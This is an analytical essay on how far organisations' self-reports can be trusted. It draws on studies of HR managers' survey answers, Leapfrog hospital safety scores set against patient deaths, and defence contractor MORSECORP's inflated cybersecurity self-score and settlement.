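In the 1990s several studies found that firms with more "progressive" personnel practices, such as performance pay and training, were considerably more profitable. Most of these studies relied on one manager per firm. In *Measurement Error in Research on Human Resource Decisions and Firm Performance*, Gerhart, Wright and colleagues (1998) checked how far such a manager's answers could be trusted. They questioned 41 human resources (HR) managers, mostly vice-presidents and directors, at 12 large firms, with at least two respondents at each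 firm.

The questions asked what percentage of the workforce each of ten practices covered. The average reliability of one manager's answer was 0.16 for practices affecting managers and professionals and 0.20 for those affecting hourly workers. This means two HR managers at the same firm agreed only slightly more than two HR managers at different firms. The estimated reliability was zero for the question about formal performance appraisals for managers and professionals. No question had data from more than ten firms, so the figures for single practices are rough.

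The same managers agreed much more closely on some other questions. Reliability was 0.83 for the number of employees per member of the HR staff and 0.71 for the ratio of payroll to revenue. Gerhart and colleagues suggest that firms regularly calculate and circulate these ratios, whereas few people have reason to work out what share of employees takes an aptitude test. The managers also agreed more about how effective the HR department was than about which practices the firm used, even though effectiveness is a matter of opinion. One HR manager's rating on a ten-question effectiveness scale had a reliability of 0.52. But these managers were assessing their own department, and Gerhart and colleagues estimated that one HR manager's score and one line manager's score for the same firm would correlate at only 0.26.

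A third ratio, HR budget to revenue, had a reliability of 0.01, although managers at the same firm agreed closely. Nearly all the managers at every firm put the ratio at about zero. Reliability measures how well answers distinguish one firm from another, so it can be low either because colleagues contradict each other or because the firms hardly differ.

Earlier studies had usually reported internal consistency, a more favorable statistic that measures whether one person's answers to related questions agree. For a three-question scale about hourly workers, internal consistency was about 0.8. When Gerhart and colleagues also allowed for differences between informants, reliability fell to 0.28, even though they had picked the three questions that performed best. One manager's answers can therefore be consistent with each other and still describe the firm poorly.

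Asking more questions does little to fix this. For managers and professionals, going from three questions to eleven would raise the reliability of one informant's score from 0.27 to 0.36, while keeping three questions and adding a second informant would raise it to 0.42. The published version of the study, *Measurement error in research on human resources and firm performance* (2000), also reports that reliability for a single informant was generally below 0.50.

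### Were the firms too large?

Mark Huselid and Brian Becker, who had produced some of the best-known findings on personnel practices and profits, objected to these figures. *Measurement Error in Research on Human Resources and Firm Performance* (Wright, Gardner and colleagues, 2000) recounts their objections. Huselid and Becker argued that the firms were too large, averaging over 40,000 employees against about 4,000 in Huselid's main study, and that no one can know what happens across so many divisions and countries. They also objected that the wording differed from that of their own more recent surveys. Finally, they argued that the head of HR knows more than a pay specialist or a divisional director, so adding such respondents lowers reliability.

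Gerhart and two of his co-authors replied in *Measurement error in research on the human resources and firm performance relationship* (2000) that none of this changed their conclusions. They had further evidence from oil refineries, which are smaller and more uniform than whole corporations. Reliability there was higher but still well short of perfect. Wright and colleagues then added three new samples.

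| Sample | Informants | Average reliability of one answer | Reliability of one person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 large corporations | HR and line executives | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| US commercial banks | HR director and a person doing the job | 0.16 | 0.21 (average of several scales) |
| 33 business units of a food-service company | Employees doing the same job | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The figure of 0.42 for the corporations overstates the reliability of their answers. On the question with the highest reliability, 0.99, every company but one reported that nearly all staff regularly took part in attitude surveys, and the other reported that very few did. Without that company, the reliability would have been much lower. Wright and colleagues also had a contact at each corporation pass on the questionnaires, and the contact may have chosen like-minded colleagues.

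At the banks, the HR director and one employee described the same job, such as teller or loan officer. They agreed best on whether people in the job received bonuses linked to the bank's profits, with a reliability of 0.47. Reliability was zero on whether these employees would be the last to lose their jobs in a crisis. Profit bonuses appear on a payslip, but respondents had to guess what would happen in a crisis that might never come.

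The food-service company seemed to answer the complaint about size, since its business units had about 500 employees each. The units also used similar technology, and 3,445 employees answered questions about their own type of job. Wright and colleagues regarded this as nearly a best case and were surprised that reliability was still so low. In one respect it was closer to a worst case, because units that belong to one company and do the same work may have similar personnel practices. Reliability will then be low however accurate the answers are, as it was for HR budgets. But the units were free to set most of their own practices, so those practices probably did differ. Wright and colleagues also counted "I don't know" as "no", which makes ignorance about recruitment tests, for example, look like disagreement.

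In these units, averaging raised reliability by as much as the formula predicts, from 0.29 for a single employee to 0.88 for the average of about 18 employees per job. The HR directors' scores correlated with these averages at 0.62. The correlation was 0.64 on individual bonuses but 0.06 on whether employees had a fair way to make complaints.

Wright and colleagues offer two explanations for such gaps. The directors may not know what happens on the shop floor, or they may be describing the firm's policy correctly while supervisors fail to carry it out. For example, a complaints procedure in the handbook may be useless in practice. Researchers who survey only the director cannot tell which explanation applies, and they may record the policy as if it were the practice.

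Huselid and Becker remained unpersuaded. Gerhart (2005), in *Human Resources and Business Performance*, put the reliability of one manager's answers at no better than 0.20 to 0.30 in studies of whole firms, and acknowledged that this creates a puzzle. Random error in a measure of personnel practices makes their effect on profits look smaller than it is, and the standard correction divides the estimated effect by the reliability. The studies had found that a one-standard-deviation increase in progressive practices was associated with about 20% better financial performance. Gerhart took the total reliability to be about 0.20, after allowing for inconsistency between questions as well as between informants, which implies a true effect of 20%/0.20, or 100%. Becker and Huselid had called an effect of 90% "implausibly large".

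So either the reliability estimates are too low or something inflated the original 20%. Huselid and Becker suspected that well-run firms also have good finance and marketing, and that the studies credited some of the effect of these to personnel practices. Gerhart raised the possibility that managers at profitable firms report more of what they believe to be best practice. If he is right, part of the managers' error depends on the firm's success, and colleagues who all know that the firm is doing well are likely to share it.

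### Choosing the best informant

The objection about the head of HR is also the main defence of single-informant surveys. One person who knows the answer is more useful than several who are guessing, and Wright and colleagues accept that poorly informed respondents add nothing. Gerhart and colleagues could not test whether the most senior person was more accurate, because their survey was anonymous. They argued that the less senior respondents could not have been generally uninformed, because the same group of managers had agreed well on staffing ratios. This argument is weak, because a manager can know a figure that circulates every quarter without knowing how many employees sit an aptitude test.

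A survey with one respondent may already draw on several people. Huselid and Becker reported that recipients often passed parts of the questionnaire to specialists, so that the person in charge of pay answered the questions about pay. This should make each answer better informed, but there is still no second answer to check it against. Wright and colleagues recommend asking who completed each section and how confident they were.

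Kumar and colleagues identified two practical obstacles to using more informants: finding enough competent ones, and deciding what to do when they disagree. They proposed averaging answers that differed slightly and having informants discuss large differences until they reached a consensus. They tried this with sales managers and fleet managers at a vehicle rental company. According to Van Bruggen and colleagues, the consensus answers were closer to the sales managers' original answers than to the fleet managers'. The sales managers were senior, and Van Bruggen and colleagues conclude that rank had shaped the consensus. The sales managers may also have been better informed, which the comparison can't rule out. Either way, a consensus answer may contain no more information than the senior manager's original answer, and it hides the initial disagreement unless researchers first record each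 informant's answer separately.

To find out which informants to trust, researchers need a case where they know the right answers. Van Bruggen and colleagues used a business game in which 67 marketing students, in 20 groups of two to four, ran simulated companies. The software held the true values of figures such as prices and advertising budgets. After a few rounds, each student recalled eight such figures without consulting the others and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 9.

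A plain average of each group's answers was off by 16.3% on average. When the researchers gave more weight to answers close to the group's average, the error fell to 14.2%. Weighting by confidence reduced it further, to 12.8%. They then made the weights steeper by raising each confidence rating to a power α:

weight of an answer = confidenceᵅ / sum of confidenceᵅ over the group

With α = 0 this is a plain average, and with α = 1 the weights are proportional to confidence. The error was lowest, at 7.9%, with α at about 13. At that value, a student with a confidence of 9 counts about 185 times as much as one with a confidence of 6, so the best average was close to using the most confident member's answer alone. This is good evidence that one well-chosen informant may know most, although the researchers had to question the whole group to find that person. The 7.9% is also somewhat optimistic,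 since they chose α after seeing which value worked best on the same answers.

Adding informants reduced error far more when their answers were weighted by confidence than when they were simply averaged. Going from one student to four reduced the error from 23.5% to 17.0% with plain averaging and to 9.0% with confidence weights, though only nine groups had four members.

A second study asked 39 students to forecast the next round's budget and how well known each brand would be. This time the researchers also weighted answers by tested competence. Weights based on the students' accuracy on other forecasts reduced the error from 26.9% to 15.3%, while weights based on their accuracy in recalling past figures reduced it only to 20.8%. A test of an informant's competence should therefore resemble the question the researcher wants answered. For example, a manager who can recall last year's training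 budget may not know whether the training works. The version published in 2002 reports the same ranking of methods, with confidence and competence weights best and plain averages worst.

The conditions were favourable, since the students had made the decisions themselves, they all had the same role, and the most accurate won prizes. Managers rarely get such quick feedback on what they believe about their firms, and their confidence may not be as good a guide to accuracy.

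Homburg and colleagues (2012), in *What drives key informant accuracy?*, studied real organisations instead, using 127 published studies that had supplemented key informants with another source and eight data sets with several informants per organisation. They examined whether accuracy depended on the subject of the question, the person answering, and the type of organisation and industry. They advise researchers to use such conditions to decide when to seek a second source. This suggests that it is a mistake to judge single informants reliable or unreliable in general. The HR studies suggest the same, since a single manager was a fairly good source on payroll but a bad one on appraisals.

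The case for asking more people is stronger for broad judgements about an organisation. *An empirical assessment of key informant approaches in quantitative organizational research*, a Bochum working paper, reports two case studies of firms' dynamic capabilities, meaning their ability to adapt as circumstances change. Both drew on assessments from the entire workforce, and in both, groups did better than single top managers. However, two organisations are a small sample, and no register records a firm's ability to adapt, so any standard of accuracy has to come from somebody's judgement. If the whole workforce had too high an opinion of its employer, this comparison might not reveal it.

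The paper suggests that researchers should decide how much error they can accept instead of searching for the most knowledgeable informant. That would be a considerable change in practice. Wagner, Rau and Lindemann (2010), in *Multiple Informant Methodology*, found that most empirical research still relied on single informants, as Kumar and colleagues had observed 17 years earlier.

Van Bruggen and colleagues would first ask whether a record of the fact already exists. If it does, researchers should use it instead of asking informants. If not, and if people's positions are likely to affect their answers, researchers should question at least one person from each position. At the rental company, that would mean at least one sales manager and one fleet manager. This would not correct an error that both have reason to make. Weighting answers by confidence would not correct it either, and could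 make it worse, because the most confident informant may be a manager who has often presented the firm's official account to customers.

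## Hospitals rating their own safety practices: the Leapfrog survey

The HR directors at the food-service company may have been describing policies that supervisors did not carry out. Researchers can also compare hospitals' answers with outcomes, because hospitals count their deaths and infections. Several have done so using a survey by the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that represents patients and the employers who buy health care in the United States.

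### What hospitals report

Leapfrog took its questions from a list of practices by the National Quality Forum, a non-profit that works on measuring the quality of care. The Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) puts the latest version of the list at 34. Leapfrog now scores some of these practices, such as hand hygiene, as separate measures and keeps only two under the name Safe Practices. One covers how a hospital's leaders manage safety, and the other covers whether the hospital surveys its staff on safety culture and acts on the results.

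The Leapfrog Group's *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026) contains 13 yes-or-no questions on leadership and 12 on culture. A hospital must say, for example, whether its board minutes show regular communication about safety risks, whether patients take part in the safety committee, whether the safety programme has its own budget, and whether executives' calendars show time for safety work such as walking the wards.

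Many people contribute to the answers. Leapfrog advises hospitals to find staff who can gather the data for each section, and *4 changes Leapfrog made to its 2024 hospital survey process*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a single department can need more than 80 hours. The chief executive or a delegate then enters everything online, typically in less than an hour, and affirms that the answers are true and reflect normal operations, though that person may know few of them first-hand. The hospital accepts liability for damages that result from inaccurate answers.

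Each of the two practices is worth 120 points, which Leapfrog divides equally among the questions, according to The Leapfrog Group's *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey Scoring Algorithms* (2026). The cut-offs work out the same for both:

| Category | Share of points | "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved the Standard | 100% | 0 |
| Considerable Achievement | 80–99% | 1–2 |
| Some Achievement | 50–79% | 3–6 |
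| Limited Achievement | 0–49% | 7 or more |

Leapfrog publishes these categories. It also converts seven survey measures, including both practices, into numbers for its Hospital Safety Grade (The Leapfrog Group, *Spring 2026 Safety Grade Town Hall Call*, 2026). The grade runs from A to F and combines survey answers with public data, such as data on infections. Hwang writes that Leapfrog encourages employers to design health benefits that steer staff away from hospitals with low grades, and encourages insurers to negotiate lower payments to those hospitals. Hospitals with good grades can pay for a licence to advertise them. A hospital can therefore lose money by answering frankly, like the cocoa farmers in Côte d'Ivoire.

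### Scores and deaths

In 2009 Leslie Kernisan and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* comparing hospitals' survey scores with their death rates. According to Medical Xpress (2009), they matched urban hospitals' answers to the 2006 survey, which covered more practices than today's, to records in the Nationwide Inpatient Sample, a large database of hospital stays. They could use 155 hospitals, 14% of those that had reported scores to Leapfrog. These hospitals had 37,033 deaths, which at a death rate of about 2% means roughly 1.8 million stays.

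To allow for hospitals with sicker patients, risk adjustment estimates, from facts such as age and diagnosis, how many of a hospital's patients would have died if its care had been average. In its simplest form:

adjusted rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × average death rate

A hospital with 30 deaths where 40 were likely, in a country with an average rate of 2%, gets an adjusted rate of 1.5%. Kernisan and colleagues also allowed for the number of patients each hospital discharged and for whether it was a teaching hospital. They then divided the hospitals into four groups by score, because Leapfrog presented its results to the public that way. A news report on the site of the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2009) gives the rates:

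| Safe Practices score | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1.97% |
| Second quarter | 2.04% |
| Third quarter | 1.96% |
| Highest quarter | 2.00% |

Choosing a hospital from the top group would not have improved a patient's chance of leaving alive. Leapfrog had cut the survey to 13 practices the year before the study came out, but scores on the shorter version were not related to death rates either.

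### Why high scores did not mean fewer deaths

Hospitals may have exaggerated, though not necessarily by lying. Administrators complained that the questions were vague, and a manager who wants a good score can interpret a vague question in the hospital's favor.

The answers may also have accurately described policies that staff did not follow. A hospital can have a sound protocol for preventing infections, for example, but its night shift may be too busy to follow it.

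Or the practices may have little effect on deaths, even when staff follow them. Debby Rogers of the California Hospital Association took this view of some of the practices. Most people who die in hospital presumably die of the condition that brought them there. If better safety could prevent 5% of deaths, and the practices prevented a fifth of those, the death rate would fall from 2% to 1.98%. No study of this size could detect such a change, although it would mean about 360 lives saved across 1.8 million stays.

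The study was also smaller than its 37,033 deaths make it seem. Each hospital has one score, so the number of hospitals matters most, and there were about 39 in each group. Suppose adjusted death rates vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to the score. The average of 39 hospitals then has a standard error of about 0.10 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.14 points. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to 0.27 points in either direction. Practices that prevented one death in ten would lower the death rate by 0.2 points, a large gain for patient safety, but the study would probably have missed it.

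These explanations reinforce each other. If high scorers do not all carry out the practices and some low scorers do, the gap in death rates between them shrinks:

visible gap = true gap × (share of high scorers who carry out the practices − share of low scorers who do)

With a true gap of 0.4 points and shares of 70% and 30%, the visible gap is 0.16 points. A study with 155 hospitals would probably have found a gap of 0.4 points but missed one of 0.16. The 2009 result is good evidence that the score was a poor guide for patients, but much weaker evidence that hospitals gave false answers or that the practices were useless.

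To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to look behind the answers:

| Explanation | Hospital's documents | What staff do on the wards | Patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Do not support the "yes" | Practice often missing | Better where the practice really exists |
| Policy not followed | Support the "yes" | Practice often missing | Better where staff follow the policy |
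| Practice has no effect | Support the "yes" | Practice in place | The same with or without it |
| Study too small or outcome too coarse | Support the "yes" | Practice in place | Better in a larger study, or on a more closely related harm |

The most helpful study would follow the same hospitals before and after they adopt a practice, comparing each hospital with itself.

### Later comparisons

Qian, Lustik and colleagues (2011), in *Association Between Leapfrog Safe Practices Score and Hospital Mortality in Major Surgery*, studied 46,409 patients who had a heart bypass, a hip replacement or a repair of the main abdominal artery. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, they found no association between the odds of dying and the hospital's score on the 2007 survey (odds ratio 1.000, 95% confidence interval 0.999 to 1.001). An odds ratio of this kind normally describes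 a one-point difference in score. If this one does, the interval for two hospitals 100 points apart is about 0.90 to 1.11, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

Deaths may be the wrong outcome for judging practices meant to prevent other harms. *Dissecting Leapfrog* (Smith, Reichert and Ameling, 2017) therefore compared the Leapfrog scores with Medicare's public data on infections, pressure ulcers and falls. The scores were not consistently associated with these outcomes either, so the choice of outcome is less likely to explain the earlier results.

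Smith and colleagues also found that most scores were close to perfect. Gavin reports in *Honesty May Not Be the Best Policy for Hospital Safety Grades* that more than half of participating hospitals reported full marks on all eight practices then in the survey. A score that is the same for most hospitals cannot predict differences between them, just as the HR managers' answers about budgets could not distinguish one firm from another.

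Either inflated answers or selection could explain so many perfect scores. Leapfrog compared each hospital's score with the average for all participants. Suppose nine hospitals score 100 and one scores 80. The average is 98 and the standard deviation is 6, so the hospitals with perfect scores are a third of a standard deviation above average, while the other is three standard deviations below. Smith and colleagues simulated how taking part would have changed the grades of hospitals that had stayed out of the survey. Even those with good infection rates would probably have received lower grades if they had reported less than a perfect score. An honest hospital with gaps in its programme therefore had good reason not to answer.

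Leapfrog disputed the criticism, saying that it "goes to extreme lengths" to verify answers and that Medicare's data might cover different periods or combine several hospital sites (Ready, 2017, *Self-Reported Quality Measures Don't Add Up, Study Says*). Such differences would weaken a correlation, but they would not explain why so many hospitals reported perfect scores.

Some comparisons have found an association between the practices hospitals report and the quality of their care. Among 1,860 hospitals that Leapfrog had urged to adopt certain practices, those where doctors ordered drugs by computer scored 95.2% on the quality of their heart attack care. Hospitals without such a system scored 92.0%, and those that chose not to report scored 90.1%. The system may not have caused the difference, since a hospital that can afford good software can probably afford other improvements. But the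 low score of the hospitals that did not report suggests that a decision not to report is also evidence about a hospital's quality.

The overall letter grade also has some value as a warning. *Hospital safety scores* (Gonzalez and Ghaferi, 2014) reports that hospitals with a D or an F had worse outcomes, including more deaths, while those with an A, B or C hardly differed from one another. The self-reports may not explain this pattern, because the grade also includes data on harm to patients. The warning also applies to very few hospitals, since only 38 of 2,366 received a D or an F in autumn 2026, according to *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026).

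Leapfrog's treatment of hospitals that do not answer has since become a legal question. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reported in May that Leapfrog was appealing against a court ruling and no longer graded hospitals that stayed out of the survey, which left 450 hospitals without a grade that spring. *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades* (Gay, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued Leapfrog in November, alleging that it gave hospitals that declined the survey the lowest possible scores without any data to support them. Penalizing hospitals that do not answer might draw more of those with gaps in their safety practices into the survey, but it would also push some to answer that would rather not be candid.

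### How Leapfrog checks the answers

The Leapfrog Group's *Data Accuracy* describes several checks on hospitals' answers. Before a hospital submits its survey, software looks for contradictions, such as intensive care beds in one section and no intensive care patients in another. Every month from July to January, Leapfrog also compares the figures with outside data and earlier surveys. A hospital that gives an implausible answer has until the end of the month to correct or justify it. If it has still not done so by 31 January, Leapfrog withdraws the entire survey and lists the hospital as having declined to report.

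These checks work better for numbers than for the Safe Practices questions, because a false "yes" about a committee is plausible. Leapfrog therefore also picks hospitals at random each month and asks for documents. This suits the Safe Practices questions, since many of them refer to minutes, budgets or calendars. Because the hospitals are picked at random, the share of their answers without supporting documents is a fair estimate of the share among all participants, and Leapfrog could use it to measure how much hospitals exaggerate.

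In February 2024 The Leapfrog Group (2024) announced the return of on-site checks at some hospitals, with the non-profit MetaStar as the inspector, and Danforth (2025) said in *Leapfrog Group Survey Updates* that they would continue in 2025. An outside inspector has less reason than the hospital to interpret a question generously, and outside assessment can change a self-score drastically, as it did for the defence contractor MORSECORP.

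### Having a policy and carrying it out

Even a perfect audit would only confirm a hospital's answer to the question Leapfrog asked. Jennifer Meddings, the senior researcher on the study by Smith and colleagues, told Gavin that consumers might be surprised by what hospitals were reporting about hand hygiene. Hospitals reported whether they had certain protocols, not how often staff washed their hands.

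The 2026 survey covers more of what hospitals do in practice, but it still does not require them to report how often staff clean their hands when they should. To meet the full standard, a hospital must usually observe at least 100 or 200 occasions a month in each unit when someone should clean their hands. It must also train staff, give them feedback or meet other conditions. A hospital that records a compliance rate of 40% can therefore meet the standard, while one with a rate of 95% can miss it by observing too few occasions. Leapfrog defends the large samples by arguing that hospitals need reliable data to know whether they are improving. This is a reasonable argument for measuring compliance, but measurement alone does not prevent infections from unwashed hands.

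Likewise, an AI developer's report that it has a safety framework does not establish that its staff completed the required tests before a release.

The part of Leapfrog's survey that comes closest to measuring performance covers computerised drug orders. Hospitals with an ordering system must test whether it warns prescribers about serious errors, and the system meets Leapfrog's standard if it catches at least 60% of the errors in the test. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* reports results for 112 hospitals from 2017 and 2018. Scores averaged 67% and ranged from 30% to 97%. The systems caught 98% of the test errors involving drug allergies but only 31% of those involving drugs unsuitable for the patient's age.

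All 112 hospitals could truthfully have said that they had an ordering system, but that answer would have hidden a threefold difference in how well those systems worked. The test measures only the software, not how doctors respond to its warnings, and a doctor who sees dozens of warnings a day may click past an important one.

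## A defence contractor scoring its own security: the MORSECORP case

American defence contractors also grade themselves on how well they protect government information on their computers. One of them, MORSECORP of Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant the firm hired the following year scored it at −142 on the same scale.

### How the scoring works

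The score measures compliance with NIST SP 800-171, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's list of 110 security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The Defense Department gave its contractors until the end of 2017 to meet the requirements. Since November 2020 they have also had to enter a score in a government database.

Under the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), a firm starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it does not meet.

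| Points lost | Likely effect of the gap | Number of requirements | Most a firm can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Intruders could exploit the network or steal data on a large scale | 44 | 220 |
| 3 | Specific and confined | 14 | 42 |
| 1 | Limited or indirect | 51 | 51 |
| Total | | 109 | 313 |

The remaining requirement is a written security plan for each system. It carries no points, because an assessor cannot score the firm without one. The lowest possible score is therefore 110 − 313, or −203.

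A firm loses 5 points if it does not limit access to authorised users, 3 if it leaves sensitive data unencrypted on mobile devices, and 1 if it lets people reuse old user names too soon. A firm that scores 0 has lost 110 of a possible 313 points, so by weight it has about 65% of the safeguards.

Partly meeting a requirement usually earns no credit, though for encryption and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) it can reduce the loss from 5 points to 3. However, a firm may count a requirement as met despite a "temporary deficiency" that it is working to fix, and the rules set no time limit for fixing it. Two honest assessors could therefore give the same firm different scores.

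The Department of Defense's rules assign "Low" confidence to any score a contractor gives itself. Confidence rises to "Medium" if trained government staff have read the firm's security plan, and to "High" if they have also examined evidence such as recent network scans. The contractor reports only a total, so an official who sees 104 in the database cannot tell which requirements the firm claims to meet.

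### From 104 to −142

The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) with MORSECORP gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January 2021 | MORSECORP reports a score of 104 |
| 2 May 2022 | It hires a consultant to look for gaps |
| 27 July 2022 | The consultant reports a score of −142 |
| 19 January 2023 | Kevin Berich sues the firm on the government's behalf |
| 9 March 2023 | The government subpoenas the firm |
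| 15 June 2023 | MORSECORP replaces the 104 with an outside score of 57 |
| October 2023 | It reports an outside score of 82 |
| May 2024 | It reports an outside score of 110 |

The 104 stayed in the database for almost 29 months, including more than ten after the consultant had reported.

The two scores are 246 points apart, or 79% of the whole scale. A score of 104 means a firm lost 6 points, perhaps for one serious gap and one minor one, while a score of −142 means it lost 252. Failing every one-point and three-point requirement would account for only 93 of those points. To lose the other 159, MORSECORP must have fallen short on at least 32 of the 44 most serious requirements. The consultant found that the firm had implemented about 22% of the list, or roughly 24 requirements.

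The low score probably makes the firm's security look worse than it was, because the scoring method gives almost no credit for half-finished work. The consultant proposed 72 plans for closing the gaps, of which 28 involved only documentation, 13 only technical work, and 31 both. Completing missing paperwork may explain how the firm gained 199 points in under 11 months, though most of the plans required some technical work.

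The scores are also 18 months apart, so security could have got worse in between, and the consultant may have been stricter than the rules demand. These explanations seem unlikely to account for 246 points. MORSECORP admitted that it had no consolidated written plan for each of its systems until 21 January 2021, the day it reported the 104. A self-assessment should review those plans, and the firm seems to have had little time to do so.

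The case came to light because Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens bring fraud claims on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*, he alleged that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply, and that the firm and its chief executive had used false statements to win contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The parties settled, so these claims were never tested at trial.

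In survey terms, Berich was a second informant in the same organisation, but the law gave him a financial reason to contradict the firm's account.

MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million plus interest. Berich's share was 18.5%, or $851,000, and the firm also paid $198,616 towards his legal costs.

### What the firm admitted

*Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the Department of Justice's press release on the settlement, lists four sets of facts for which the firm accepted responsibility. It had used an outside email host without making sure the host met the required security standards. It had not fully implemented the 110 requirements between January 2018 and February 2023, and it had lacked the written plans until January 2021. It had also reported a score of 104, received the −142, and left its reported score unchanged until three months after the subpoena.

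MORSECORP did not admit fraud. In the settlement, the United States only "contends" that the firm's claims for payment were false or fraudulent. The firm also did not admit that it knew the 104 was wrong when it reported it. It admitted that it had not implemented every requirement, but this does not show that it knew the score was wrong, because a score of 104 already means that at least one requirement was unmet. Under the settlement, the government can still bring criminal charges or pursue individuals.

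The delay is therefore better established than any intention to deceive in 2021. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first under the Act based on a contractor's failure to update its self-score promptly after a consultant gave it a lower one. The consultant's report showed the government when the firm had been warned, and a firm that never hires a consultant creates no such evidence. Liability for false scores may therefore discourage voluntary outside assessments, even as it encourages more careful self-scoring.

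How strongly it encourages care depends on the chance of being caught. Half of MORSECORP's $4.6 million was restitution. Suppose that a firm gains an amount *R* from an inflated score, and that if caught it must pay back *R* and the same again as a penalty. If the probability of being caught is *p*, then

expected payment = p × 2R

This exceeds the gain only if *p* is above one half. Legal fees, lost contracts and the threat of prosecution also deter false claims, but a firm that thinks detection is unlikely may still expect to profit. The Act also applies only because contractors bill the government. An AI developer that answers a voluntary questionnaire is not claiming payment for its answers, although other laws may impose duties on it.

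### How common such gaps are

MORSECORP's case shows how large a gap can be, but not how often large gaps occur. Arnold & Porter (2025) count it as the ninth settlement under a cyber-fraud initiative that the Justice Department announced in 2021, and the third to focus on NIST SP 800-171. About 200,000 companies supply the Defense Department, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Many of them hold no sensitive information. But nine settlements reveal little about the rest, because a case like this one needs an insider who knows the facts and is willing to sue.

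Poor compliance was not confined to one firm. GAO recounts that in 2019 the Defense Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found that contractors did not consistently implement the required safeguards. That finding does not show that their scores were inaccurate, because a contractor with weak security may report it honestly.

Many apparently did. MeriTalk (2026) reports on an annual survey of contractors, which covered 302 firms in 2026. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned the survey.

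| Year | Average self-score | Extremely or very confident that the score is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −25 | |
| 2023 | −15 | |
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

An average score of −25 means that firms reported losing an average of 135 of 313 points, whereas hospitals reported nearly perfect scores to Leapfrog. Contractors as a group were evidently willing to report serious gaps, at least while low scores were common.

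The later figures are harder to interpret, because firms may have improved their security before outside assessments became compulsory, or they may have scored themselves more generously. The fall in confidence seems to support the second explanation, but contractors could also have learned more about the requirements and become more critical of their own answers. Only 67% of the firms in the 2026 survey said they had submitted a score, and those with the worst security may be among the rest.

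Among surveyed firms that had been through an outside assessment, 63% said they passed on the first attempt. A firm is unlikely to book an assessment it expects to fail, and 97% had paid for outside help to prepare, so roughly a third seem to have been too optimistic. This is the closest the survey comes to measuring a typical gap. It is an imperfect measure because a firm can fail by a few points, firms that had not yet sought an assessment may be less well prepared, and some may have been reluctant to admit a failure to the interviewer.

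The government has the data for a better estimate of how much contractors overrate themselves. A contractor must submit a self-score before the government's own staff carry out a "High" assessment, so the Defense Department should have two scores for each firm it has assessed this way. The average difference between them would measure the overrating, just as comparing survey answers with tax records measured errors in reported earnings. It might still understate the problem among other contractors, since a firm that knows inspectors are coming has reason to score itself carefully. The department could avoid this by choosing firms at random and comparing the inspectors' scores with those already in the database.

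### Outside assessors and a named official

The Inspector General's finding led the Defense Department to create the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, and it simplified the programme in 2024. CMMC adds few security requirements for most contractors. Its main purpose is to verify that they meet the existing ones. GAO describes three levels, which depend on the information that a contract involves:

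| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The firm, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified | 110 | The firm, every three years |
| 2 | The same, if related to defence | 110 | An accredited outside organisation, every three years |
| 3 | Critical | 110 plus 24 more | Defense Department staff, every three years |

Level 2 still scores firms by subtracting points from 110. According to a compliance guide by Ancitus, full certification requires a score of 110. A firm with at least 88 can receive a conditional certificate if its remaining gaps are of a permitted kind, and then has 180 days to close them. A score of −142 would fall far below both thresholds.

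The outside assessors are private organisations that charge contractors, so an assessor with a reputation for strictness could lose customers. An accreditation body oversees them to limit this risk. The assessors are still more independent than the firm's own staff, and they must examine evidence that officials reading a database never see.

At every level, the firm must also affirm each year that it meets the requirements. Ancitus calls the person who submits this statement the Affirming Official. Like the hospital executives who sign Leapfrog's survey, Affirming Officials may have little first-hand knowledge of what they are signing for, so the signature does not by itself make the score more accurate. But it does give the official a strong reason to ask the security staff for evidence before signing, and having to sign every year makes it harder for a firm to leave an outdated score in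 place for years.

### Objections and the suspension of outside assessments

The Defense Department began phasing in CMMC on 10 November 2025, starting mainly with self-assessments. The second phase, due a year later, would have required outside assessments for many contracts. Small businesses, which make up about three quarters of the department's suppliers, had long complained about the cost.

Estimates of that cost depend on what they include. In 2021 the Defense Department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, has since estimated a small firm's compliance costs at $593,800 per certification if it needs an outside assessment, and at about $388,600 if it can assess itself. If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar, about two thirds of the expense would remain without the outside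 assessor. Most of the burden would then come from meeting and documenting the requirements, which contractors have had to do since 2017.

The other complaint was about delay. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who said there were only around 100 outside assessors and that the programme needed thousands to reduce waiting times and fees. GAO had warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials could issue waivers, but GAO pointed out that frequent waivers would undermine the purpose of verification.

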